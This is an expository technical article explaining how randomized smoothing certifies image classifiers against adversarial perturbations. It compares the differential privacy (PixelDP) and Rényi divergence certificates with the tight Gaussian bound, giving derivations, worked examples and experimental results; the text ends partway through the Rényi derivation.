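# Robustness certificates from differential privacy and Rényi divergence, and why they fell short of the tight Gaussian bound

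## What does it mean to certify a classifier that adds noise to its input?

Randomized smoothing is a method for making a classifier provably stable against small malicious changes to its input. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. If that class is far more common than the others, it can be proved that no change below a certain size will alter the result. Three papers, spread over about a year, proved this for essentially the same procedure, but each arrived at a different size. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, based the first proof on differential privacy, a theory about protecting individuals whose records are in a database. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the last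 proof and showed that its guarantee can't be improved without knowing more about the classifier.

These malicious changes, called adversarial perturbations, can be so slight that a person may not notice them, yet they make an accurate neural network return the wrong class. In the slides for a talk on their defence, Lecuyer and colleagues show a giant panda that Google's image classifier Inception-v3 labels as a teddy bear after a perturbation of size 0.52 and as a teapot after one of size 1.06. Size is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness steps (from black to white), ten pixels by 80 steps each, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

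Most defences proposed before 2018 were supported by experiments in which the defended network withstood the attacks its designers tried. Stronger attacks then broke many of these defences. A certificate, by contrast, covers every perturbation up to a given length, including those no attacker has thought of.

The noisy procedure needs two classifiers. The base classifier f is any classifier at all, usually a neural network, and it processes the noisy copies. The smoothed classifier g is the one whose answers people use:

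g(x) = the class that f returns most often on x + noise, where the noise follows N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each coordinate of the image receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. PixelDP, the system Lecuyer and colleagues built, averages the network's scores for each class instead of counting votes. The same reasoning covers both methods, because a vote is a score that is either 0 or 1.

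In the panda example, suppose that f returns "panda" on 90 percent of the noisy copies and "teddy bear" on most of the others. The probability of the most likely class, p_A, is then 0.9, and the probability of the runner-up, p_B, is less than 0.1. The certified radius is computed from p_A, p_B and σ, and no perturbation shorter than it can change the answer of g. The radius grows with p_A, because an attacker then has to change f's answer on more of the noisy copies.

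A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, even if the prediction is wrong. A smoothed classifier that confidently mistakes the panda for a bear still gets a certified radius for "bear". The radius is a lower bound, so g may also be stable beyond it, but the certificate doesn't prove this.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use a small batch of noisy copies (100 in their experiments) to guess the winning class, then a much larger one (100,000) to find a lower bound on p_A that is wrong at most once in a thousand times. For p_B they use 1 − p_A, which treats all other classes as a single class. All worked numbers below use this binary case and treat p_A as known, because sampling error affects the three certificates alike.

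### Two clouds of noise

The three papers differ only in how they treat one probability problem. Let x be the clean image, v the perturbation and r its length. Noisy copies of the clean image follow the distribution P = N(x, σ²I). If the attacker submits x + v instead, the noisy copies follow Q = N(x + v, σ²I), which has the same shape as P but is centred on x + v.

The base classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class. Call A the set of points that f assigns to the winning class. Then p_A is just P(A), the share of the first cloud that falls inside A. Under attack, the share of votes for the same class is Q(A). In the binary case g keeps its answer as long as Q(A) is above one half. (With several classes and a separate value for p_B, one also needs an upper bound on the runner-up's share under Q, and the answer holds as long as the lower bound stays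 above the upper one.)

So the question is this. We know P(A). How small can Q(A) be?

For one particular v, we could answer by sampling from Q. But a certificate has to hold for every v up to length r, and there are infinitely many. The decision regions of a large network are too complicated to describe, so we know A's probability under P but not where A lies. If the tenth of the first cloud that f gets wrong lies on the side opposite to the direction of v, the attack increases the majority for the correct class. But a certificate has to allow for that tenth lying on the side v points towards, in which case the attack pushes the cloud further into the region f gets wrong.

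Certification is possible because P and Q overlap. When two distributions are close, no set, whatever its shape, can have a high probability under one and a very low probability under the other. Any measure of closeness that gives such a bound yields a certificate, and the three papers use different measures.

Total variation distance, a crude measure, shows how this works. It is the largest gap |P(S) − Q(S)| over all sets S. For two Gaussian clouds it equals 2Φ(s/2) − 1, where s = r/σ is the size of the perturbation in units of noise and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. At s = 0.5 the distance is 0.197, so the "panda" share of 0.9 can fall no lower than 0.703, and g still returns "panda". At s = 1 the distance is 0.383 and the guaranteed share is 0.517, barely above one half. The guaranteed share drops to one half just short of s = 1.05, so the certificate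 covers no larger perturbations.

This bound is loose. At s = 1, the set that attains the gap of 0.383 is the half of space nearer to x than to x + v, which has probability 0.69 under P. The panda region has probability 0.9, and no set with that probability can lose as much as 0.383. Total variation is a single number for the pair of clouds, so the bound subtracts the same loss for every set, whatever we know about P(A). How loose a certificate is in this way depends on how tightly its measure bounds the loss for sets with the probability we know.

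The three published certificates use richer measures:

- PixelDP uses the pair (ε, δ) from differential privacy, which limits by what factor, and by what additional amount, a probability can differ between the two clouds.
- Li and colleagues use Rényi divergence, which summarises the ratio of the two densities by one of its moments.
- Cohen and colleagues use no summary at all: with an argument from the theory of statistical tests, due to Neyman and Pearson, they find the exact minimum of Q(A) for a given P(A).

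*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) derives nearly all of these measures from a single quantity, the likelihood ratio, which is one distribution's density at a point divided by the other's. The paper also interprets this ratio through a guessing problem, in which someone sees one noisy observation and has to guess which of two distributions produced it. The more the distributions overlap, the more often the guesser errs, and the measures differ in how much detail they give about those errors.

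For the two Gaussian clouds, the likelihood ratio at a point depends only on how far the point lies along the direction of v, because the clouds are identical in all other directions. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has about 150,000 coordinates, and noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it a distance of nearly 200, hundreds of times the length of the perturbations under discussion. Neither the number of coordinates nor the distance the noise moves the image affects the comparison between P and Q. Every measure of their closeness is a function of s alone, so the three certificates can be compared on a single scale, whatever the image or the network.

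### Differential privacy, for databases and for images

Differential privacy dates from 2006 and was developed to protect individual records when statistics about them are published. Suppose a hospital holds 1,000 patient records and wants to publish the number of patients with diabetes. An outsider who already knows the other 999 records could work out the last one from the exact count, so the hospital adds random noise to it. The patient's privacy then depends on how close the distribution of the published figure is to the distribution it would have if that one record were different.

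A randomized computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality holds in both directions because the pair can be taken in either order. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1, so the two distributions nearly agree. The δ term allows one probability to exceed e^ε times the other by a small amount.

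Suppose the true count is 130, changing one record would make it 129, and the hospital adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10. This release satisfies the definition with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.0001. The probability that the published figure exceeds 135 is 0.309 when the count is 130 and 0.274 when it is 129. The definition allows the first probability to be as high as 0.370, so the bound is loose for this event, but the same ε and δ must work for every event.

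In privacy work, δ has to be tiny. Sarwate and colleagues point out that a mechanism that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full has δ = 1/n, and practitioners usually want a value far below that.

Nothing in the inequality depends on rows. Lecuyer and colleagues state the definition with a general distance between inputs: the guarantee must hold for all pairs whose distance is at most 1, in whatever units one likes. Counting the entries in which two databases differ recovers the usual definition. Apply the same count to images, with pixels in the place of records, and the guarantee covers an attacker who changes a few pixels as much as he wants, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign. For the perturbations considered here the right distance is Euclidean length. "One record changed" becomes "the image moved by at most r", and the inequality for a noisy image reads

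P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S) + δ for every set S,

with the same statement holding when P and Q change places. Setting S = A turns this into a lower bound on Q(A), namely e^(−ε) · (P(A) − δ), and that is the kind of bound a certificate needs. No secret is at stake in this use of the theory, and it is unrelated to the better-known practice of training a network so that its training data stay private.

So far the guarantee covers the noisy image, but the certificate has to cover the network's output. Under a rule called post-processing, any further computation on the output of an (ε, δ)-differentially private computation is also differentially private, with the same ε and δ. This is because the network returns "panda" exactly when the noisy image lands in the set A of images it labels "panda", and the inequality already holds for all sets. If the network makes random choices of its own, the inequality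 holds for each fixed set of choices, and therefore also after averaging over them.

The proof therefore does not depend on the number of layers, the training method or the shape of the decision regions. These still affect the radius, because a network that classifies noisy images poorly will have a low p_A and therefore a small radius or none. The rule's one condition, which Lecuyer and colleagues spell out, is that the computation after the noise must not have access to the clean image. A connection that carries clean pixels around the noise to a later layer would void the guarantee.

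Cohen and colleagues write the perturbation as δ, and Lecuyer and colleagues write it as α. Here v always means the perturbation, δ the privacy parameter, and α the order of a Rényi divergence.

### The order of the papers

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* first appeared on 9 February 2018 as *On the Connection between Differential Privacy and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*. It gave the first certified defence for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier certification methods analysed a network's internals and could not handle networks large enough for ImageNet. In September 2018 Li and colleagues published the Rényi argument, which gave a larger radius. Cohen and colleagues published the Neyman–Pearson argument in February 2019. They replaced the name PixelDP with "randomized smoothing" because their analysis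 no longer involved differential privacy, and they described both earlier guarantees as loose, meaning that g is always more robust than either guarantee shows.

A loose certificate is still valid, but it needs more noise to cover the same radius, and more noise makes images harder to recognise. The closeness of the clouds depends only on r/σ, so a method that certifies half the radius at a given p_A must double σ to certify the full radius at that p_A. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, ordinary accuracy fell from 67 percent at σ = 0.25 to 57 percent at σ = 0.5 and 44 percent at σ = 1.

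## How did PixelDP turn a privacy guarantee into a robustness certificate?

A neural network that classifies images gives each class a score between 0 and 1 and returns the highest-scoring one. Adversarial perturbations succeed because a slight change to the pixels can change these scores a great deal. Lecuyer and colleagues wanted a network whose scores provably can't change much. In their analogy, the image is the database, each pixel is a row, and the scores are the statistics the hospital publishes.

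Differential privacy uses two numbers, ε and δ, to limit how far the distribution of a network's random scores can shift. A robustness certificate must also apply to a single prediction and state how large an attack it covers. PixelDP therefore adds a layer of random noise to the network and averages the scores over many runs. It then checks whether the best average score leads by too much for an attack of a given size to overturn.

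### The noise layer

On each run, the network computes h(x) + Z, where h is the part of the network before the noise and Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The remaining layers turn this sum into scores. In the simplest design, h(x) = x, so the network adds the noise directly to the pixels.

An attacker has no influence on the noise, but h may magnify his perturbation before the noise comes in. The largest factor by which it can do so is its sensitivity:

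Δ = the maximum of ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of different images x and x′.

Both lengths are Euclidean here. (PixelDP also handles attacks measured by the sum of the absolute pixel changes, for which noise from the Laplace distribution is an alternative.) An attack of size L moves the centre of the noise cloud by at most Δ·L, so the guarantee depends on how large σ is compared with that distance. PixelDP sets σ with a formula from the privacy literature:

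σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ · L / ε, for ε no greater than 1.

With this much noise, the scores are (ε, δ)-differentially private for any two images at most L apart. The technique was well established by 2018. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) traces it to 2006 work by Dwork and colleagues, which Dwork and Roth improved in 2014.

The required noise grows in proportion to the attack size and the sensitivity, and it shrinks as ε grows. It depends much less on δ. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises the square root only from 2.54 to 4.34. With σ and δ fixed, doubling the attack size doubles ε. Privacy researchers call this group privacy, because it also describes what happens when two records change instead of one.

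The proof starts from the likelihood ratio of the two clouds. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, recall that at a point drawn from the first cloud, the logarithm of this ratio follows a normal distribution. Its mean is s²/2 and its standard deviation is s, where s = ΔL/σ. Call a point bad if the logarithm exceeds ε there. Now take any set S and split it into its good and its bad points. On the good points, the first cloud's density is at most e^ε times the second's, so they contribute at most e^ε · Q(S) to P(S). The bad points contribute at most the total probability of all bad points. Therefore

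P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S) + P(bad).

This is the definition of differential privacy, with P(bad) in the role of δ. A larger σ makes s smaller and bad points rarer, and the formula sets σ large enough to keep their probability below δ. Because the formula uses a simple upper bound on the tail of the normal distribution, it gives a larger σ than necessary. For the hospital's ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.0001, it gives σ = 14.5, although 10 is enough.

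The limit on ε matters for the certificate later. The formula lets the noise shrink in proportion to 1/ε, but Balle and Wang prove that for large ε, and any δ of practical interest, Gaussian noise must have a standard deviation of at least Δ·L/√(2ε), which shrinks much more slowly. With δ = 0.05, the formula's value would drop below this minimum at an ε of about 13, and the privacy guarantee would no longer hold. The usual proof covers only values of ε up to 1, and PixelDP stays within that range.

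### Where to put the noise

Differential privacy survives post-processing, so the guarantee at the noise layer also holds for everything computed after it. A designer can therefore put the layer anywhere, as long as they can bound the sensitivity of the computation before it. Lecuyer and colleagues discuss four positions.

With the noise on the image itself, h leaves its input unchanged and Δ is exactly 1. Nothing needs calculating.

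PixelDP can also add the noise after the first layer. In most image networks this layer is linear, meaning it multiplies the image by a matrix W. Its sensitivity is then the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector, called the largest singular value of W. This also holds for convolutions, the small filters that a network slides across an image, because a convolution can be written as a large matrix of mostly zeros. If a layer doubles every pixel value, for example, its sensitivity is 2, so the formula requires twice the noise, which has the same effect as adding the original noise to the pixels.

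Sensitivity is harder to calculate when the noise is added deeper in the network. The sensitivity of two consecutive layers is at most the product of their sensitivities. The common ReLU step, which replaces negative values with zero, has sensitivity 1, so it doesn't increase the bound. But the product describes the worst case, in which every layer stretches the same perturbation by its maximum factor, so the bound becomes looser with each layer. Lecuyer and colleagues see no workable bound of this kind for batch normalization, a step in many image networks that rescales intermediate values. They recommend adding the noise early.

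The remaining option is to put the noise in a separate auto-encoder, placed in front of an existing classifier. An auto-encoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and engineers often use one to remove noise from pictures. It is much smaller than a large classifier, so it trains faster. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues used Google's already trained Inception-v3 network as the classifier and trained only the auto-encoder from scratch.

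The certificate depends only on the noise added at prediction time, so one could train the network without noise. Lecuyer and colleagues found that almost no images then received a certificate. Cohen and colleagues explain that at moderately high σ, noisy images have almost nothing in common with natural ones, so a network trained without noise may not classify them correctly. PixelDP therefore trains with noise, using a single draw for each image.

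Training can reduce the errors caused by noise after the first layer simply by making that layer's output larger. If training multiplied the first layer's weights by ten and divided the next layer's by ten, a ReLU network would treat clean images exactly as before, but the noise would have a tenth of its former effect. The sensitivity Δ would also grow tenfold, so the fixed σ would no longer support the stated ε and δ. Lecuyer and colleagues prevent this by holding Δ at or below 1. For Euclidean attacks, they adjust the first layer's weights after each training step so that the weight matrix again has sensitivity 1. They train the layers after the noise in the ordinary way.

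### From distributions to average scores

Write A_k(x) for the score of class k on one noisy run. This score is random, but its average E[A_k(x)] is a fixed number for each image, and PixelDP returns the class with the highest average. Lemma 1 of *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* shows how far an attacker can shift such an average. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and are (ε, δ)-differentially private for changes of size up to L, then

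E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_k(x + v)] + δ

for every perturbation v no longer than L. The same inequality holds with x and x + v exchanged.

The proof takes two lines. The average of a random quantity between 0 and 1 equals the probability that it exceeds t, integrated over all t from 0 to 1:

E[A_k(x)] = ∫₀¹ Pr[A_k(x) > t] dt.

For each t, the scores above t form a set of outputs, so the privacy inequality applies to it:

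∫₀¹ Pr[A_k(x) > t] dt ≤ ∫₀¹ (e^ε · Pr[A_k(x + v) > t] + δ) dt = e^ε · E[A_k(x + v)] + δ.

The δ comes out of the integral unchanged because the range of scores has length 1. With scores from 0 to 10, the last term would be 10δ, and with unbounded scores the lemma would hold only for δ = 0. If the network outputs a single class instead of scores, the average is the probability that it outputs class k, and the lemma reduces to the definition of differential privacy for a single set.

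An early version of the paper wrongly claimed that the bound also held for negative outputs. Suppose a network outputs +1 on half of its runs and −1 on the other half, so its average is zero. The bound would allow this average to rise to at most δ, because e^ε times zero is zero. But the probability of +1 can grow by a factor of nearly e^ε, which raises the average well above δ. Lecuyer and colleagues corrected the statement by bounding the positive and negative parts of the output separately. Their results for classifiers didn't change, because class scores are never negative.

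### The robustness condition

An attacker who wants to change the answer has to bring the average score of the winning class k below that of some other class i. Lemma 1 limits both movements. The winner's average can't fall below

e^(−ε) · (E[A_k(x)] − δ),

and the average of class i can't rise above

e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ.

The answer is safe if the lowest possible value for the winner is still greater than the highest possible value for every rival. Multiplying both sides by e^ε and moving δ to the right gives the robustness condition:

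E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · max E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε) · δ,

where the maximum is over all classes other than k. The exponent is 2ε because one factor of e^ε covers the winner's possible loss and another covers the rival's possible gain.

Lecuyer and colleagues built all their experimental networks with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. The condition is then approximately

E[A_k(x)] > 7.39 · max E[A_i(x)] + 0.186.

Suppose "panda" has an average score of 0.95 and no other class has more than 0.02. An attack of size L can't push "panda" below 0.33 or raise another class above 0.10, so the answer stays "panda". Suppose instead that the scores are 0.90 for "panda" and 0.10 for "teddy bear". In the worst case, "panda" falls to 0.313 and "teddy bear" rises to 0.322, so PixelDP can't certify the answer for size L. With only two classes, these values of ε and δ require a top score above 0.903 for certification.

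If the average scores are exact and the condition holds, no perturbation up to size L changes the answer, whatever the value of δ. Privacy researchers often think of δ as the chance that the protection fails, but a certificate with δ = 0.05 is not wrong one time in twenty. The condition already accounts for the largest effect this δ can have, which is to shift each average score by an additional 0.05. A larger δ only makes the condition harder to meet.

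The possibility of error comes from estimating the averages. PixelDP runs the network n times with fresh noise and uses the observed means. For these it needs error bounds, and one source of them is Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1. With K classes and confidence η, every observed mean lies within

√( ln(2K/(1 − η)) / (2n) )

of the true average, for all classes at once. With ten classes, 300 runs and 95 percent confidence, this margin is about 0.10. PixelDP then applies the robustness condition to the pessimistic ends of the margins: the winner's observed mean minus its margin, and each rival's observed mean plus its margin. If the condition still holds, the certificate is correct with probability at least η, and more runs can bring η as close to 1 as one likes. In their talk slides, Lecuyer and colleagues calculate how many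 runs it takes merely to identify the top class. With ten classes, a lead of 0.1 and 99 percent confidence, the answer is about 1,500.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how much the scores vary. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore also consider empirical Bernstein bounds, which use the observed variation and are narrower when the scores vary little. Votes have an exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval. In their tests, votes gave higher certified accuracy than ordinary scores, partly because of these narrower margins and partly because counting votes drives the averages further apart. The voting version did slightly worse against actual attacks.

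In a privacy application, repeated runs would weaken the guarantee, because each new noisy answer about the same database reveals a little more. They don't weaken PixelDP's guarantee, which is about the true averages, because the runs serve only to estimate those averages. Lecuyer and colleagues note that an attacker could still exploit the sampling error by submitting the same image until an unlucky estimate produces a false certificate, or by gaining control of the random number generator.

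### Solving for the radius

So far the designer has picked L in advance. Once the network exists, σ is fixed, and one can ask for the largest attack that a particular prediction survives. For a given σ and attack size r, the calibration formula allows many pairs of ε and δ, with a smaller ε requiring a larger δ. Every pair holds for the same two clouds, so PixelDP can use whichever pair certifies the largest attack.

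Cohen and colleagues later solved this problem in closed form for votes, with noise on the image itself (so that Δ = 1). Solving the calibration formula for δ gives

δ = 1.25 · exp(−σ²ε² / (2r²)).

As r grows, δ grows with it, until the robustness condition fails. In terms of the vote probabilities, the condition is

p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε) · 1.25 · exp(−σ²ε² / (2r²)).

Isolating the exponential, taking logarithms and solving for r gives the certified radius for one choice of ε:

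r < σε / √( 2 ln( 1.25 · (1 + e^ε) / (p_A − e^(2ε) · p_B) ) ).

PixelDP's radius is the largest value of the right-hand side over all permitted ε. The calibration formula requires ε ≤ 1, and p_A − e^(2ε) · p_B must be positive, so ε must also be less than ½ ln(p_A/p_B).

For p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 and σ = 1, the second limit is 2.30, so the first limit applies and the best choice is ε = 1. Then e² · 0.01 = 0.074, so the denominator inside the logarithm is 0.99 − 0.074 = 0.916. The numerator is 1.25 · 3.718 = 4.648. Their ratio is 5.07, its logarithm is 1.624, and the square root of twice that logarithm is 1.802. The certified radius is 1/1.802, or about 0.555.

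The δ for this result is 0.246. The certificate is valid at this value, even though a hospital that released statistics with the same δ would give its patients almost no privacy protection.

For a less confident prediction with p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the best ε is about 0.94 and the radius is 0.39σ. Total variation certified a radius of almost 1.05σ for the same panda, and the whole difference comes from the calibration formula. Even if every noisy copy gets the same class, so that p_A = 1, PixelDP's radius is only 0.57σ, because ε can't go above 1.

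A prediction's certified radius can be larger or smaller than L, the attack size for which the designer built the network. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the noise is 2.54 times L. A prediction with p_A = 0.99 then gets a radius of 1.41L, and no prediction can get more than 1.45L.

### The experiments of 2018

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five image datasets. ImageNet was by far the largest, with 1.4 million training photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour pictures in 10 and 100 classes, SVHN has house numbers from Google Street View, and MNIST has handwritten digits.

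For ImageNet, they built an auto-encoder with three convolutional layers, added the noise after the first one, and fed the auto-encoder's output to Inception-v3. They then trained Inception for another 20,000 steps, with the auto-encoder's weights frozen, to adapt it to this input. For CIFAR and SVHN, they used a wide residual network with the noise after the first convolution, and for MNIST a small convolutional network. They had to remove a step from the residual networks that standardizes each image's brightness and contrast, because it made the sensitivity depend on the image. To their surprise, the undefended networks became more accurate without it.

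The table shows the percentage of clean test images that each network classified correctly, for several design values of L. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Design value | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.2 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 78.6 | 77.5 |
| L = 0.03 | 99.1 | 96.1 | 93.3 | 73.4 | – |
| L = 0.1 | 99.1 | 93.1 | 87.0 | 62.4 | 68.3 |
| L = 0.3 | 98.2 | 79.6 | 70.9 | 44.3 | 57.7 |
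| L = 1.0 | 11.0 | 28.2 | 44.3 | 22.1 | 37.7 |

At L = 0.1, the defence lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on ImageNet and 8.5 on CIFAR-10. (The paper's summary swaps these two figures.) At L = 1.0, the noise had a standard deviation of about 2.5, many times the range of a pixel, and the MNIST network did little better than guessing among ten digits.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given threshold. Lecuyer and colleagues summarize their ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results as 60 percent certified accuracy against attacks up to size 0.1, though the detailed figure for ImageNet is 59 percent for attacks smaller than 0.09. The ImageNet network with L = 0.3 reached 40 percent for attacks up to 0.2.

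More noise improved certified accuracy only at larger thresholds. On CIFAR-10, the network with L = 0.1 had higher certified accuracy than the noisier one with L = 0.3 up to a threshold of 0.14, and lower accuracy beyond it. The radius formula predicts a switch at about this point, since a network built for L = 0.1 can't certify a radius above 0.145.

Lecuyer and colleagues tested the networks by attacking 1,000 randomly chosen test images with a method by Carlini and Wagner, then among the strongest available. The attack follows the gradient of the network's scores. Random noise makes this gradient unreliable, which alone can make a defence look strong, so they averaged the gradient over 20 noise draws at every step.

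On ImageNet, attacks of size 0.5 reduced the accuracy of the undefended Inception network to 11 percent, while the PixelDP network with L = 0.1 stayed above 60 percent. At size 1.5, accuracy was 0 percent for the undefended network and 30 percent for the PixelDP network. The PixelDP network often withstood attacks more than three times as large as any it could be certified against, which suggests that the certificates understated its robustness.

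The PixelDP paper compared its defence on SVHN with an earlier certified one by Wong and Kolter. Under attacks of size 0.5, PixelDP had an accuracy of 55 percent and the earlier defence 17 percent. Both figures measure accuracy under one attack, not certified accuracy. The comparison was also uneven because Wong and Kolter had released only a small network for SVHN, as their method didn't scale to large ones. They had also designed their method against a different kind of attack, which limits the change to each pixel. Against such attacks, PixelDP was slightly ahead for very small changes (58.8 to 57.1 percent at 0.015) and behind for larger ones (22.8 to 32.7 percent at 0.03).

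Adversarial training, the strongest uncertified defence at the time, generates attacks during training and teaches the network to classify the attacked images correctly. On CIFAR-10, Lecuyer and colleagues compared PixelDP with a network that Madry and colleagues had trained this way. The two were about equally accurate on clean images (87.0 and 87.3 percent) and under Euclidean attacks of size up to 1.2. When attackers could instead change every pixel by up to 0.01, PixelDP's accuracy was 69 percent, 8 points lower than that of Madry's network. At 0.06, PixelDP's accuracy dropped to zero, while Madry's network was still 22 percent accurate.

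Unlike the adversarially trained network, PixelDP could mark individual predictions as safe. A user who accepted only predictions with a certified radius above 0.05 still got answers for more than 60 percent of the images, and 93.9 percent of those answers were correct. Under attacks up to size 1.1, the accepted predictions were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than those of Madry's network. This could be useful in applications that can hand doubtful cases to a person.

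PixelDP barely slowed training. A step on CIFAR-10 took at most 0.66 seconds, compared with 0.65 without the defence. Prediction became much slower because the network had to run many times on each image. A certificate typically needed about 300 runs, which took 0.42 seconds, 42 times as long as a single run. When only the prediction was needed, 25 runs were enough.

A radius of 0.1 is very small, equivalent to changing a single pixel by about 25 brightness steps. A year later, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. They used noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and at that noise level PixelDP's formula can't certify a radius above 0.143.

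## How does Rényi divergence give a larger certified radius?

For a prediction with p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, PixelDP certifies perturbations up to 0.555σ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Gaussian Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) changes only the measure of closeness, keeping the same noise and vote, and certifies up to 1.908σ for the same prediction, more than three times as much.

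The certificate uses Rényi divergence, which has a short, exact formula for Gaussian noise. The formula gives the divergence that an attack of length r creates between the noisy versions of the original and attacked inputs. The classifier can't increase this divergence. Changing the winning class requires a minimum divergence, so if the attack creates less than that, the prediction stands.

### A moment of the likelihood ratio

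Let P again be the clean cloud and Q the attacked one. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_P[(Q/P)^α].

The likelihood ratio Q/P is the attacked cloud's density divided by the clean cloud's, and E_P is the average over points drawn from the clean cloud. The expectation is therefore the α-th moment of the ratio. According to *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010), Rényi derived the divergence from postulates that a measure of information should satisfy. Li and colleagues use it for α above 1.

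The first moment can't distinguish the clouds, because the average of Q/P under P is always 1. Higher moments depend on how much the ratio varies around 1. If the clouds coincide, the ratio is 1 everywhere, so every moment is 1 and every divergence is 0. Otherwise, the ratio is above 1 at some points and below 1 at others, and raising it to a power α greater than 1 gives more weight to the large values. As α grows, the result depends more on the few points where the attacked cloud is much denser than the clean one.

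As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(Q/P) over points drawn from Q. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest value of Q/P at any point. For two shifted Gaussians, this ratio has no upper bound, so the limit is infinite. PixelDP needs its δ for the same reason, since no finite e^ε bounds the ratio at every point.

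The formula for Gaussians takes one calculation. Only the direction of v matters, so let t be a point's position along v, measured from x in units of σ. Under the clean cloud, t is a standard normal variable, and the likelihood ratio is exp(st − s²/2), with s = r/σ. For a standard normal t, the average of exp(ct) is exp(c²/2). Taking c = αs gives

E_P[(Q/P)^α] = exp(−αs²/2) · exp(α²s²/2) = exp(α(α − 1)s²/2).

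The logarithm, divided by α − 1, is

D_α(Q‖P) = αs²/2 = αr²/(2σ²).

At s = 1, the second moment of the ratio is e, about 2.7, and the divergence of order 2 is 1. The fifth moment is e^10, about 22,000, while the divergence of order 5 is only 2.5. Swapping the two distributions usually changes the Rényi divergence, but it doesn't for these Gaussians, because the formula contains r only as r².

### From clouds to votes

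To get a certificate, we have to turn the formula's comparison of noisy images into a comparison of votes. Let A be the region of images that the base classifier labels "panda". The ratio Q(A)/P(A) is the average of the pointwise ratio Q/P over the part of the clean cloud inside A. The function t^α curves upwards when α is above 1, so the α-th power of an average is at most the average of the α-th powers. Replacing the pointwise ratios in A by their average therefore never increases the α-th moment.

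Doing this for every class turns the two clouds into two lists of vote shares, p for the clean image and q for the attacked one, with

D_α(q‖p) ≤ αr²/(2σ²).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that applying the same computation to two random quantities cannot increase the divergence between them. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012), which Li and colleagues cite for Rényi divergence, proves the inequality as its first theorem. The inequality plays the same role here as post-processing does in PixelDP, and is just as general.

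### The least divergence that changes the winner

Number the classes so that p_1 = p_A is the largest share of the clean votes and p_2 = p_B the second largest. The remaining task is to find, among all lists q in which class 1 no longer leads, the one with the smallest divergence from p. Lemma 1 of Li and colleagues gives its value:

D_α(q‖p) ≥ −log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2m), where m = (½(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)).

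m is a kind of average of p_A and p_B. It approaches their geometric mean, √(p_A · p_B), as α approaches 1, equals their harmonic mean at α = 2, and falls towards p_B as α grows.

For the proof, note first that minimising the divergence is the same as minimising the moment inside it,

F(q) = Σ p_i · (q_i/p_i)^α.

F is convex and has its lowest value at q = p, so it can't rise along a straight line from any q to p. If some class j has overtaken class 1 in q, the two classes tie somewhere on that line. The search therefore only needs to cover lists in which class 1 ties with another class.

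Suppose the rival is class 2, and call the share of each q_0. Together the two contribute q_0^α · (p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)) to F. By the definition of m, this equals 2m · (q_0/m)^α. The tied pair thus contributes exactly what two classes would if each had a clean share of m. After this replacement the clean shares no longer add up to 1 but to

S = 1 − p_A − p_B + 2m,

which is less than 1 whenever p_A exceeds p_B.

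Dividing F by S gives a weighted average of the α-th powers of the ratios q_i/p_i, with m in place of p_A and p_B. The weighted average of the ratios is 1/S, because the attacked shares add to 1. The average of the powers is at least the power of the average, so F ≥ S · (1/S)^α = S^(1−α). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives the lower bound −log S, which proves the lemma.

Equality holds when all the ratios are the same, which identifies the minimising list:

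q_1 = q_2 = m/S, and q_i = p_i/S for every other class.

The top two classes tie, and all the others grow by one common factor. Tying with a class that has fewer clean votes than the runner-up would take more divergence, because S would be smaller. For the same reason, we can replace p_A with a lower bound and p_B with an upper bound, as we must when we estimate them by sampling.

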